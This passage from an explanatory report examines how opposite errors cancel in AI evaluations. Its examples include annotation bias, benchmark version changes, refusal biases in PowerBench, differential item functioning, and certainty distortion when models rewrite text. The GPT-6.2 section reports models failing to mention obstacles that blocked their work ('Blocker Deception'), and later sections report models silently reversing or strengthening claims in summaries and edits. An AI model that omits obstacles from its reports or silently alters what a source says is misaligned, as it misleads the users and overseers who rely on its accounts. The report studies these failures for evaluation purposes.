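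An annotator can label more accurately and still give a worse total. When Zephyr reasoned briefly before answering, its miss rate fell from 31.6% to 20.2%. Its estimate rose to 47.0%, which implies that its false-alarm rate also fell slightly, to about 22%. Zephyr made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the errors no longer cancelled out, so the estimate was 4 points too high. Choosing the prompt with the most accurate total would therefore have given less accurate labels.

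The audit recommends labelling 50 to 100 posts by hand before using a model on a whole collection. If 43 posts in a sample of 100 are hateful, a miss rate of 32% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is imprecise but enough to show that the model misses many hateful posts.

### The drift to neutral on abortion

On abortion, the errors didn't cancel. The test has 280 tweets, of which 67.5% are against abortion, 16.4% are in favour and 16.1% have the label "none". All three models underestimated opposition with all four prompts. These are the signed errors in percentage points:

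| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Labelling function | Brief reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr | −39.6 | −42.5 | −39.3 | −37.9 |
| Mistral | −23.6 | −30.4 | −29.3 | −13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | −23.6 | −21.4 | −20.4 | −26.8 |

With the neutral prompt, the models understated opposition by 24 to 40 points, and the average of their three estimates would still be 29 points too low. Changing only the prompt moved Mistral's estimate from 37.1% to 53.9%, so two researchers using the same tweets and model could have described public opinion quite differently.

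The audit calls this neutrality bias, because the models used the label "none" too often. But part of the shortfall could come from ordinary mistakes. When two thirds of the tweets belong to one class, random errors remove more tweets from that class than they add. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would put opposition at 33%, which is 34 points too low. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could check which labels the misclassified "against" tweets received. Random errors would split them about evenly between "favour" and "none", while a drift to neutral would put most of them in "none", along with most of the misclassified tweets in favour of abortion.

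Zephyr's estimate of 27.9% was lower than random labels would give, so it probably avoided the label "against". The evidence covers only one topic on one platform, and the audit suggests repeating the test with the same benchmark's tweets on feminism and atheism.

### Gains and losses behind a stable score

A new version of a model can look slightly better than the old one even when the two succeed on quite different questions, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared successive versions of two small models by having each version answer 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, ten times each. Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. The index is the change divided by its standard error, and a change is considered reliable if the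 index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Here, that required at least two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten on a question.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions with a reliable gain | 321 | 306 |
| Questions with a reliable loss | 270 | 254 |
| Net gain in questions | 51 | 52 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Cacioli gives the total number of reliable changes for Llama as 426, not 591. More than half of the questions could not show a change, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong.

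Many of the changes were large. Among the Qwen questions that changed, the median change was nine answers in ten, so Qwen 3 almost always failed some questions that Qwen 2.5 almost always got right. To check against chance, Cacioli shuffled the version labels and found that this could produce up to 299 losses for Qwen, more than the 254 observed. The check seems to test whether gains and losses are balanced, since tossing a coin for each of the 560 changed questions would give about 280 losses, with an upper limit of about 299. It doesn't show that the losses are noise, and it can't explain why a model that was right nine times in ten on a question is now nearly always wrong.

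The losses also depended on the subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 improved in economics, psychology and physics but got worse in law. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher overall score would have got worse answers to legal questions. Some movement in both directions is unavoidable, since a model's accuracy on questions it nearly always gets right has more room to fall than to rise, but that wouldn't explain why one model family got worse in physics and the other in law.

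Testing each question only once detects these changes poorly. For the Llama pair, it missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable.

A single model can show the same pattern when only the surrounding text changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions and measured how each question's success rate changed. They tested eight models on four benchmarks, with 20 answers per question both with and without the nonsense. These are some of the results, in percentage points after the accuracy column:

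| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Average absolute change | Average drop in worst tenth of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

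The last two columns exclude the noise floor, which Zhang and colleagues estimated by resampling answers to the questions without nonsense. For GPT-4.1, gains and losses of about 2 points each cancelled completely. Gemini had the largest absolute change in the study, but most of it was improvement, so its average shows the effect quite well.

Nearly 90% of the total change came from the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions. These questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, so a developer can't use one model's failures to predict another's. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its success rate would change, but barely predicted whether it would rise or fall.

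The models used minimal or no reasoning, and more reasoning reduced the instability. GPT-5.4 was unstable after random web pages and unrelated questions and answers, as well as after pages of nonsense, which few users would put before a question. This matters for AI agents, which often work with long files and search results. An agent that deletes the wrong file because of irrelevant text doesn't make up for it by succeeding at another task.

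### Countries and languages in PowerBench

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) shows cancellation both between groups and between models. It measures how often 24 models, half from US and half from Chinese developers, refuse requests that would shift power. In some requests the user gains power and nobody loses any. In others the user wants someone else to lose power, or wants to take that power for themselves. Models are also likely to refuse the control requests, such as one for a very dark story, but these don't shift anyone's power.

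To test for geopolitical bias, Martorell and colleagues gave the models each request twice. In one version, the user came from the US or an allied country and the other party came from China or one of its allies. The other version swapped them. Average refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the two versions. But the researchers also measured the direction of disagreement for each model and dropped its sign before averaging, so models that leaned opposite ways could not cancel out. On power-shifting requests, this average was 0.14 higher than chance would produce. They found no such excess on the control requests, or when they swapped two neutral countries.

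These figures use different scales, so the contrast between them is weaker than it looks. The gap in refusal rates equals the direction of disagreement multiplied by the share of verdicts that change. If the swap changes 10% of a model's verdicts and 57% of those changes go one way, the direction is 0.14 (57% minus 43%) and the gap is only 1.4 points, even if every model leans the same way. The gap may therefore be small partly because nationality rarely affected the verdict.

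The geopolitical biases cancelled only partly in the signed results. When a user wanted someone else to lose power, the odds of refusal were 17% lower if the target was on the US side. The result for power grabs was similar but weaker, and not statistically significant. Models from US and Chinese developers leaned the same way, so a balanced mix of developers didn't remove the bias.

Biases also went in different directions for different kinds of request. Martorell and colleagues compared requests in which the US was the target with requests in which the user was American:

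| Kind of request | Odds of refusal with the US as target, relative to a US user | Favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User gains power, nobody loses | 1.15 | US users |
| Target loses power, user gains none | 0.79 | Users from other countries |
| User takes power from the target | 0.84 | Users from other countries |

In an average over all three kinds, the advantage and disadvantage for US users would partly cancel. The swap itself can also make biases cancel. Models refused more often when the user was from China or its allies, and also when the other party was. On control requests the two effects were about equal, so swapping the two parties made no difference. The result correctly showed that neither position was worse, but it didn't show that requests involving these countries were refused more often.

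Language biases cancelled more fully. Averaged over models, refusal rates for the eight languages were within 5 points of each other. Within a single model, though, the odds ratio between the most and least refused language was typically 1.5 to 2 times what chance would produce. The models differed in which languages they refused more often, with average correlations between their language rankings of only −0.01 to 0.13.

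The cancellation doesn't help someone who uses only one model. It also depends on giving every model equal weight. When Martorell and colleagues weighted the models by their traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, 40% of the weight went to GPT-5.6 Luna. With those weights, the odds of refusal for a typical power grab were about 30% higher in Hindi and French than in English. Most of that difference disappeared when they left out Luna.

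Some biases didn't cancel. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, 71% to 76% of the changed verdicts on power-shifting requests were new refusals.

The researchers call their findings preliminary. The models answered without reasoning. The automated judge that identified refusals had been checked against human judgments on only 60 replies, all in English, although it agreed with a second judge about equally well in every language.

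### Differential item functioning

Psychologists and exam boards have studied cancellation between test questions for decades. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from two groups have the same ability but different chances of answering it correctly. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (Graziotin et al., 2020) gives the example of a coding test with imperial units, which may be harder for programmers from continental Europe. If many questions have this problem, the total score may be unfair too. Psychologists call this differential test functioning.

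Item response theory, the usual framework for such tests, describes each question with a curve that shows how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A common version is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is ability and b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which someone has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination a determines how steeply the curve rises. If a question works differently for groups A and B, each group has its own curve. The area between the curves can be measured with or without the sign:

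signed area = ∫ [P_A(θ) − P_B(θ)] dθ

unsigned area = ∫ |P_A(θ) − P_B(θ)| dθ

As Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) explain in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, Raju derived formulas for both areas in 1988. With the curves above, the signed area is just the question's difficulty for group B minus its difficulty for group A. Suppose a test has three questions, each with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 for group A:

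| Question | Difficulty for B | Discrimination for B | Signed area | Unsigned area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 1.69 |

At average ability (θ = 0), members of A have a 50% chance on both X and Y, while members of B have a 38% chance on X and a 62% chance on Y. Both groups therefore average one correct answer out of two. At θ = 1, A averages 1.46 correct answers and B averages 1.44. The total of X and Y is practically fair, although exam boards would conventionally class the bias in each question as moderate. If someone dropped Y from the test, the bias in X would no longer cancel.

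On question Z, errors cancel within a single question. At θ = 1, members of B have an 88% chance of answering correctly and members of A have a 73% chance, but at θ = −1 their chances are 12% and 27%. The signed area is zero even though the question puts weak candidates in B at a disadvantage, because it gives strong candidates in B an equal advantage. Psychologists call this pattern non-uniform DIF, and Cichrová and colleagues recommend an unsigned measure for it because signed areas can cancel.

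The usual tests for DIF can't detect a bias that makes every question equally harder for one group. The Mantel–Haenszel test, for example, compares members of the two groups who have the same total score. If their totals are equal, one group can't do better on every question, so an advantage on some questions must come with a disadvantage on others. A uniform bias would instead look like lower ability. Researchers can detect it only if they have some questions, or some outside measure of ability, that they trust to be fair.

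### Applications to language-model benchmarks

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI benchmarks, with models in place of people. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applies them to HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. After matching 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on their overall tendency to refuse, the study found 13 of 398 requests on which the two developers' models still differed.

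This could happen if the overall score combined different abilities. HarmBench has direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues note that results on the copyright requests depend largely on what a model has memorised. If one developer's models did better on copyright and the other's on dangerous requests, they could have equal totals but differ in opposite directions on individual requests. When the researchers matched models separately on each kind of request, only one of the 13 differences remained. They caution that separate matching can also remove real differences between developers, and that the groups were small.

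In the same study, closed models averaged 0.78 and open ones 0.51, yet the test found no individual requests on which matched closed and open models differed. A large overall difference can therefore exist without any DIF, and a DIF test would miss it. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) has this limitation by design, because it adjusts the effects for different model families so that they average zero on each question. The result can show that a question suits one family better than another, but not that it is too easy for all of them.

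*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested whether translated benchmark questions were harder or easier than in English. It gave two benchmarks in several languages to more than 100 models, all with under 20 billion parameters, and used the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least as a common reference for judging the others. On average, 48.3% of the tested questions had shifted in difficulty in MGSM, a set of maths problems, and 31.8% in Global MMLU, which covers many subjects. The average shift across all tested questions was equivalent to changing the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

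These shifts are absolute, so they don't show how much harder and easier questions offset one another in the total. Model rankings stayed fairly stable, however. When Dhar and colleagues chose half of the questions by their difficulty in one language and used them to rank new models in another, the median correlation with the full ranking was 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for Global MMLU. A question that becomes harder for every model lowers all their scores without necessarily changing their order. The shifts therefore matter more to a developer checking whether a model is worse in Swahili than in English than to one who only wants the best model for Swahili.

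Another method drops the assumption that a stronger model has a better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places models and questions on a two-dimensional map, where the distance between a model and a question represents how well the question suits the model. Two models with the same overall performance can have different positions on the map because they do well on different questions.

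### Fewer improper actions and more omissions in GPT-6.2

Faults of different kinds can similarly offset each other. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of its alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a separate section, "Blocker Deception".

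Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of tasks with improper actions fell from 6% to 4%, while the share in which the model failed to mention an obstacle rose from 4% to 6%. If no task had both faults, the combined failure rate would stay at 10%. Whether the new model is better would depend on how much harm each fault does. A user may notice an improper action, but a user who doesn't know that a file was missing may rely on a report that omits some of the data. The two faults also need different remedies. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, and it could hardly have written those instructions from a combined score.

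### When cancellation is harmless

Opposite errors do no harm if people use only the total and the errors still cancel when they use it. If a researcher wants to know only how many of those 500 tweets are hateful, Zephyr's count is right. An exam board that always uses questions X and Y together can usually accept their opposite biases, especially if replacing the questions would make the test worse in other ways.

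Independent random errors, like the erratic grader's, tend to offset one another in any large sample, but Zephyr's errors balanced only because its miss rate and false-alarm rate happened to produce about as many misses as false alarms on that mix of tweets. With a different mix, the total would be biased, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

It also matters whether the errors cancel within each case or only across cases. Suppose one grader marks essays a point too high and another a point too low. If both grade every essay and the school averages their two marks, each student gets a fair mark. If each grades half of the essays, the school's average is still right, but every student's mark is wrong by a point.

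## Softened or inflated claims in text that stays factually correct

A model that rewrites a text can keep every fact and still change how strongly the text asserts its conclusions. Suppose a researcher writes the middle sentence below about a migraine drug, and two models rewrite it:

| Version | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Weakened | Among 240 patients, those who took the drug had 30% fewer migraines, but this does not establish that the drug prevents them. |
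| Original | Among 240 patients, those who took the drug had 30% fewer migraines, which suggests that the drug may prevent them. |
| Strengthened | Among 240 patients, those who took the drug had 30% fewer migraines, which shows that the drug prevents them. |

A factuality check that compares the number of patients and the size of the effect would pass all three sentences. But a doctor might prescribe the drug after reading the third and not after reading the first.

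Scores for similarity in meaning also miss such changes. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had two models edit 400 scientific findings to make them sound more or less certain. The median edit changed only two to four words, and the median similarity between original and edited sentences was close to 1, the maximum.

Evaluators can check the strength of claims separately. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for summaries with six questions about certainty, such as whether a summary omits words like "may". Four of the six test only for overstatement, so the weakened sentence above would pass them, and a model that added doubt to every finding would score well on them.

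### How to measure a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues define the certainty difference between a text and its rewrite as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

where c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. Their main measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. It splits by direction:

certainty distortion = share with δ > 0 + share with δ < 0

In practice c is hard to measure. Older classifiers, which score one text at a time, could often detect a drop in certainty but rarely an increase. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" a conclusion and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it.

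The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts directly, without telling it which was the original. It chose from five answers, ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", and judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If both verdicts favoured the same text, the researchers kept the weaker verdict. If the verdicts favoured different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

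In an early test of this method, the judge recognised 99 of 100 weakened texts and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. In 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it found an increase in certainty in 9 and a decrease in 4. A distortion rate of about 13% could therefore be noise, although some of those pairs may have differed slightly.

The researchers also compared the judge with 129 people, each of whom rated 20 pairs from a set of 240. The people agreed only weakly with each other, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, against 0.34 for a typical participant. This is a good reason to trust the judge more than any one person, but it doesn't rule out bias in one direction. A judge that rated every rewrite one step too certain would still put the pairs in nearly the same order, so its correlation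 would hardly change.

### Rewrites that sound more certain

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased both kinds of sentence, rewrote the scientific ones as if for the New York Times, and simplified the radiology ones. The last two columns below show how many times a model raised certainty for each time it lowered it.

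| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
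| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Distortion affected up to 75% of rewrites, and most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scale for paired verdicts, that is a direction of +0.20 to +0.33, a moderate tilt. The clearest exception was Llama, which lowered certainty more often than it raised it in radiology. An older classifier gave lower distortion rates but also showed a tilt toward higher certainty in most models, so the tilt probably doesn't come only from the judge.

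Most of the changes were slight. If we count only pairs in which the judge found one text clearly more certain, the distortion rate in the news task falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the news sentences would seriously mislead a reader. Even in these pairs, four of the five models raised certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they lowered it.

Part of the imbalance could arise because a cautious sentence has more room to become certain than to become more cautious. To check this, the researchers ranked the scientific findings by certainty. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the 100 least certain findings but weakened only 20% to 50% of the 100 most certain. If the room for change were the whole explanation, the two ranges should be similar.

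Shortening doesn't fully explain the tilt toward stronger claims either. Deleting "may" makes a sentence more certain, but several models strengthened 45% to 55% of findings in the news task even when the length changed by no more than one word. Journalistic habits may contribute. Human-written news versions of the same findings had a distortion rate of 23.9%, well below the models' rates, but the journalists may have had other information and weren't trying to preserve the original sentence.

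In radiology, increases in certainty accumulated when a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five, while decreases stayed below 15% for four of the five models. In one chain, the description of fluid around the lungs changed from "could be there" to "may be present" and then to a definite statement that it was present. A reader who compared each version only with the previous one might have accepted every change. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

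Belem and colleagues then told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original degree of certainty. Averaged over the models, the share of rewrites that changed the original's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news sentences. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so an evaluator who looked only at the average direction would wrongly think the instructions had solved the problem.

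Earlier evidence also points towards inflation. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied a related change, in which a result about the patients in one trial becomes a statement about patients in general. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, and Claude models did so least. Model summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with summaries by human experts. Asking for accuracy made broad generalisations more common. All ten models are now old, and newer ones can respond to the same request in the opposite way.

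### Defensive writing

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* that recent GPT models often weaken researchers' claims when asked to prepare a paper for review. They call a change defensive if it narrows or questions a claim and nothing in the material the model received supports the change.

They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release. Twelve models each received one paragraph at a time, with a request to revise it so that it would hold up under peer review. An automated coder then looked for three kinds of ungrounded qualification:

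- a statement that the results don't show or establish something
- a limitation or doubt that isn't in the source
- a vague restriction, such as "in the evaluated settings"

The main measure is

100 × number of sentences with an ungrounded qualification / number of words

One sentence with an ungrounded qualification in a 128-word paragraph, the average length of the originals, would give a rate of 0.78 per 100 words. When the researchers inserted sentences of known types, the coder flagged 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and 6% of the ordinary claims and genuine limitations.

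The coder also listed 482 claims in the original paragraphs and checked how each rewrite handled them. A claim counted as softened if the rewrite made it more tentative or confined it to the tested settings. It counted as retracted if the rewrite said the original claim was false or unproven.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
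| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

Softening increased gradually over successive GPT models, but only GPT-6 Astra often retracted claims. It retracted 38, while no other model retracted more than about five.

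When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added ungrounded qualifications, and GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0.03. A separate experiment compared different requests. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
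| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% |

Any rewording can make a claim look a little weaker, so the 9% for polishing is roughly the baseline for softening. Asking for scientific accuracy had almost the same effect as peer review. Anticipated criticism seems to matter more than the goal of getting the paper accepted.

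Criticism from the model itself had a much larger effect. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed a paragraph and then revised it in response to its own review, it retracted 25% of the claims. GPT-5.5 retracted 11%, and Claude Opus 5.5 only 1%. One paragraph originally described the authors' network as more stable, and the revision stated that they did not claim this.

Missing results don't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's caution. Some caution is understandable when a model sees only one paragraph and none of the evidence in the rest of the paper. But GPT-6 Astra also added the most qualifications to analysis and discussion paragraphs when it wrote them from a sheet with the paper's method and results, including unfavourable ones.

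### Softening that corrects an overclaim

Researchers sometimes overstate their findings, and a model that softens an overstated claim improves the paper. Evaluators can't tell whether a model has done this by comparing the rewrite only with the original. As with hedging on political topics, they have to compare the model's change with the change the evidence warrants.

Liao and colleagues had two PhD students read the full papers and check 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's responses to the request about reviewers' concerns. The automated coder had marked 46 of these as retracted. The students didn't know which model or request had produced the rewrites.

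Both students considered 18 of the changes to be retractions. They agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. None of the 18 retracted a claim that both students thought the paper supported. Eight retracted claims that the results contradicted or only partly supported, and another eight retracted a paper's explanation of a result. For example, one paper explained why its method did better on certain datasets, and GPT-6 Astra rightly pointed out that the comparison didn't isolate the cause.

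The added qualifications did less well. The students checked 60 of them, 36 from GPT-6 Astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification was accurate but gave a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

GPT-6 Astra's most drastic changes were mostly corrections, but most of its smaller additions were unnecessary. The coder marked far more changes as retractions than the students did, so the coder's figure of 7.9% may be too high.

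This check can't show how often the model leaves a well-supported claim alone, because the researchers chose mostly claims that the model had changed. We need the equivalents of a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, that is, the share of overstated claims the model softens and the share of accurate claims it softens. Claims that the authors stated too weakly would complete the test:

| | Overstated claims | Accurate claims | Understated claims |
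| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Softens | Leaves alone | Strengthens |
| Tilt towards caution | Softens | Softens | Leaves alone or softens |
| Tilt towards certainty | Leaves alone or strengthens | Strengthens | Strengthens |

Liao and colleagues provide some evidence on the middle column. They had another model label all 482 claims using only the evidence sheets. Two annotators checked 12 claims that the model had labelled overstated or contradicted and confirmed none of those labels, so Liao and colleagues drew no conclusions from the labelling. The annotators did confirm nine of the 12 "supported" labels they checked. GPT-6 Astra softened 35% of the claims labelled "supported", compared with 9% for the four models from other developers. Some of this softening may have been harmless, such as adding "on these benchmarks", but the difference suggests that GPT-6 Astra is somewhat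 biased towards caution and also tends to correct overstatement. Neither Liao and colleagues nor Belem and colleagues tested claims that authors had understated.

The right reference also depends on the task. Someone who asks for a more accurate paper wants the model to follow the evidence, but someone who asks for a summary usually wants to know what the source says, even if the source is wrong. A model writing a summary can report a false claim as written and note separately that it is false.

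In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how faithfully models summarize 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair had the same structure and style, but one made a central claim that agreed with what models normally accept as true or appropriate, while the other's central claim conflicted with it. The researchers counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Every model they tested was less faithful to the conflicting claims, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries changed "confirmed" to "claims", and others stated the opposite of the source without warning.

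The pairs show that a model can treat a claim differently depending on its content, even when the source states both versions with equal confidence. This doesn't seem to explain the results for ordinary scientific findings, where Belem and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's own view of a claim and how it changed the claim's expressed certainty.

An overall rate of unfaithfulness would also combine different kinds of failure. On safety-related topics, one version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed the conflicting claim in 46.9% of its summaries, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to write a summary in 46.6% of cases. A user can see a refusal and look for another summary, but is unlikely to notice a reversal without reading the source.

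### AI reviewers and human readers

Defensive writing may persist partly because automated reviewers reward it. Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score paragraphs from 1 to 10, assuming that all the numbers were correct. Paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had revised to address reviewers' concerns scored 1.22 points higher overall than paragraphs it had only polished.

The researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the qualifications from 144 rewrites by four models to isolate their effect. The overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points, and the score for soundness fell by 1.12. The deletions made the paragraphs about a fifth shorter, and the scores fell most where Grok removed the most words. But even when it removed less than 15% of the words, the overall score fell by 0.41. The reviewers seem to value the qualifications themselves, although most of the ones the students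 checked were redundant.

This bias differs from other biases of automated judges, such as a preference for their own output, because the scoring criteria encourage it. The instructions defined soundness as a match between the claims and the evidence in the paragraph, and narrower claims are easier to match. Training a writing model on such scores would probably make its writing more defensive while raising its scores.

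Four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs reacted differently. Each read 10 polished paragraphs and 10 revised to address reviewers' concerns, and never saw both versions of the same paragraph.

| Rating | Polished | Revised for reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of reading (1 to 7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort to understand (1 to 7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

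The readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show whether the revision made the text harder to understand. Four people are also too few to represent readers in general, and the two versions differed in other ways besides their qualifications. The lower certainty rating is acceptable where a claim was overstated, but the extra effort is a drawback either way.

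### Opposite results from the two studies

Belem and colleagues found mostly inflation, while Liao and colleagues found mostly softening. The clearest reason is that the studies used different tasks and worded their requests differently. Preparing a paper for review requires a model to look for weaknesses, but paraphrasing a sentence or making it suitable for a newspaper doesn't. The request alone can make a large difference, as GPT-6 Astra softened 9% of claims when polishing and 33% when revising for review.

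Softening rates also vary by model. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under review, Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% of claims and GPT-6 Astra softened 38%. Belem and colleagues mainly tested small or older models, and none from the GPT-6 generation.

The two studies also measured different things. Belem and colleagues counted changes in both directions, while Liao and colleagues published results only for claims that a rewrite softened, retracted or dropped, although their coder could also mark a claim as strengthened. A count of added qualifications can't fall below zero, so neither that count nor Liao and colleagues' published results would show it if a model strengthened many claims while polishing.

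Even a single model can lean both ways. Belem and colleagues tested some larger models on two of the tasks, including GPT-5.4:

| Task for GPT-5.4 | More certain | Less certain | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting scientific findings as news | 15.1% | 31.0% | −15.9 points |
| Paraphrasing radiology sentences | 16.2% | 2.8% | +13.4 points |

GPT-5.4 made news sentences less certain twice as often as more certain, but it made radiology sentences more certain nearly six times as often as less certain. The two net changes average about −1 point, which would wrongly suggest that the model has almost no tilt. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned the opposite way from GPT-5.4 on news, with 31.7% of its sentences more certain and 24.0% less certain.

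Averaging the two studies would hide the problem in the same way. Suppose a university uses one model to write press releases and another to revise papers, and the first raises certainty by as much as the second lowers it. The average change would be zero, even though the press releases would sound too certain and the papers too doubtful.

### Shifted opinions and weak corrections

Changing the strength of claims can also change what a writer appears to think. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied on it heavily than among people without access.

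This resembles the drift to neutral labels on abortion, but here the text appears under a person's own name. The comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one because participants chose how much to use the model, and people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Participants who used it only lightly wrote essays much like those of the group without access.

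The same researchers had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning only slightly and in varied directions. The models' edits were larger and mostly moved the essays in the same direction, even when they were told only to correct grammar or make minimal changes.

The researchers measured this movement with numerical representations of each text, which may reflect formality and word choice as well as opinion. They rely mainly on examples to argue that the edits favour self-driving cars. In one, a student argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America was not ready. When asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the first claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and deleted "perhaps" from the second. This reversed one of the student's judgements and made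 the other more certain. A good factuality check should catch the reversal, but it could easily miss the deleted word.

The direction differs even within this study. Heavy use of a model was associated with more neutral essays on money, while editing seemed to make essays on self-driving cars more favourable. A test that measured only neutrality, or only support, would show only part of the change.

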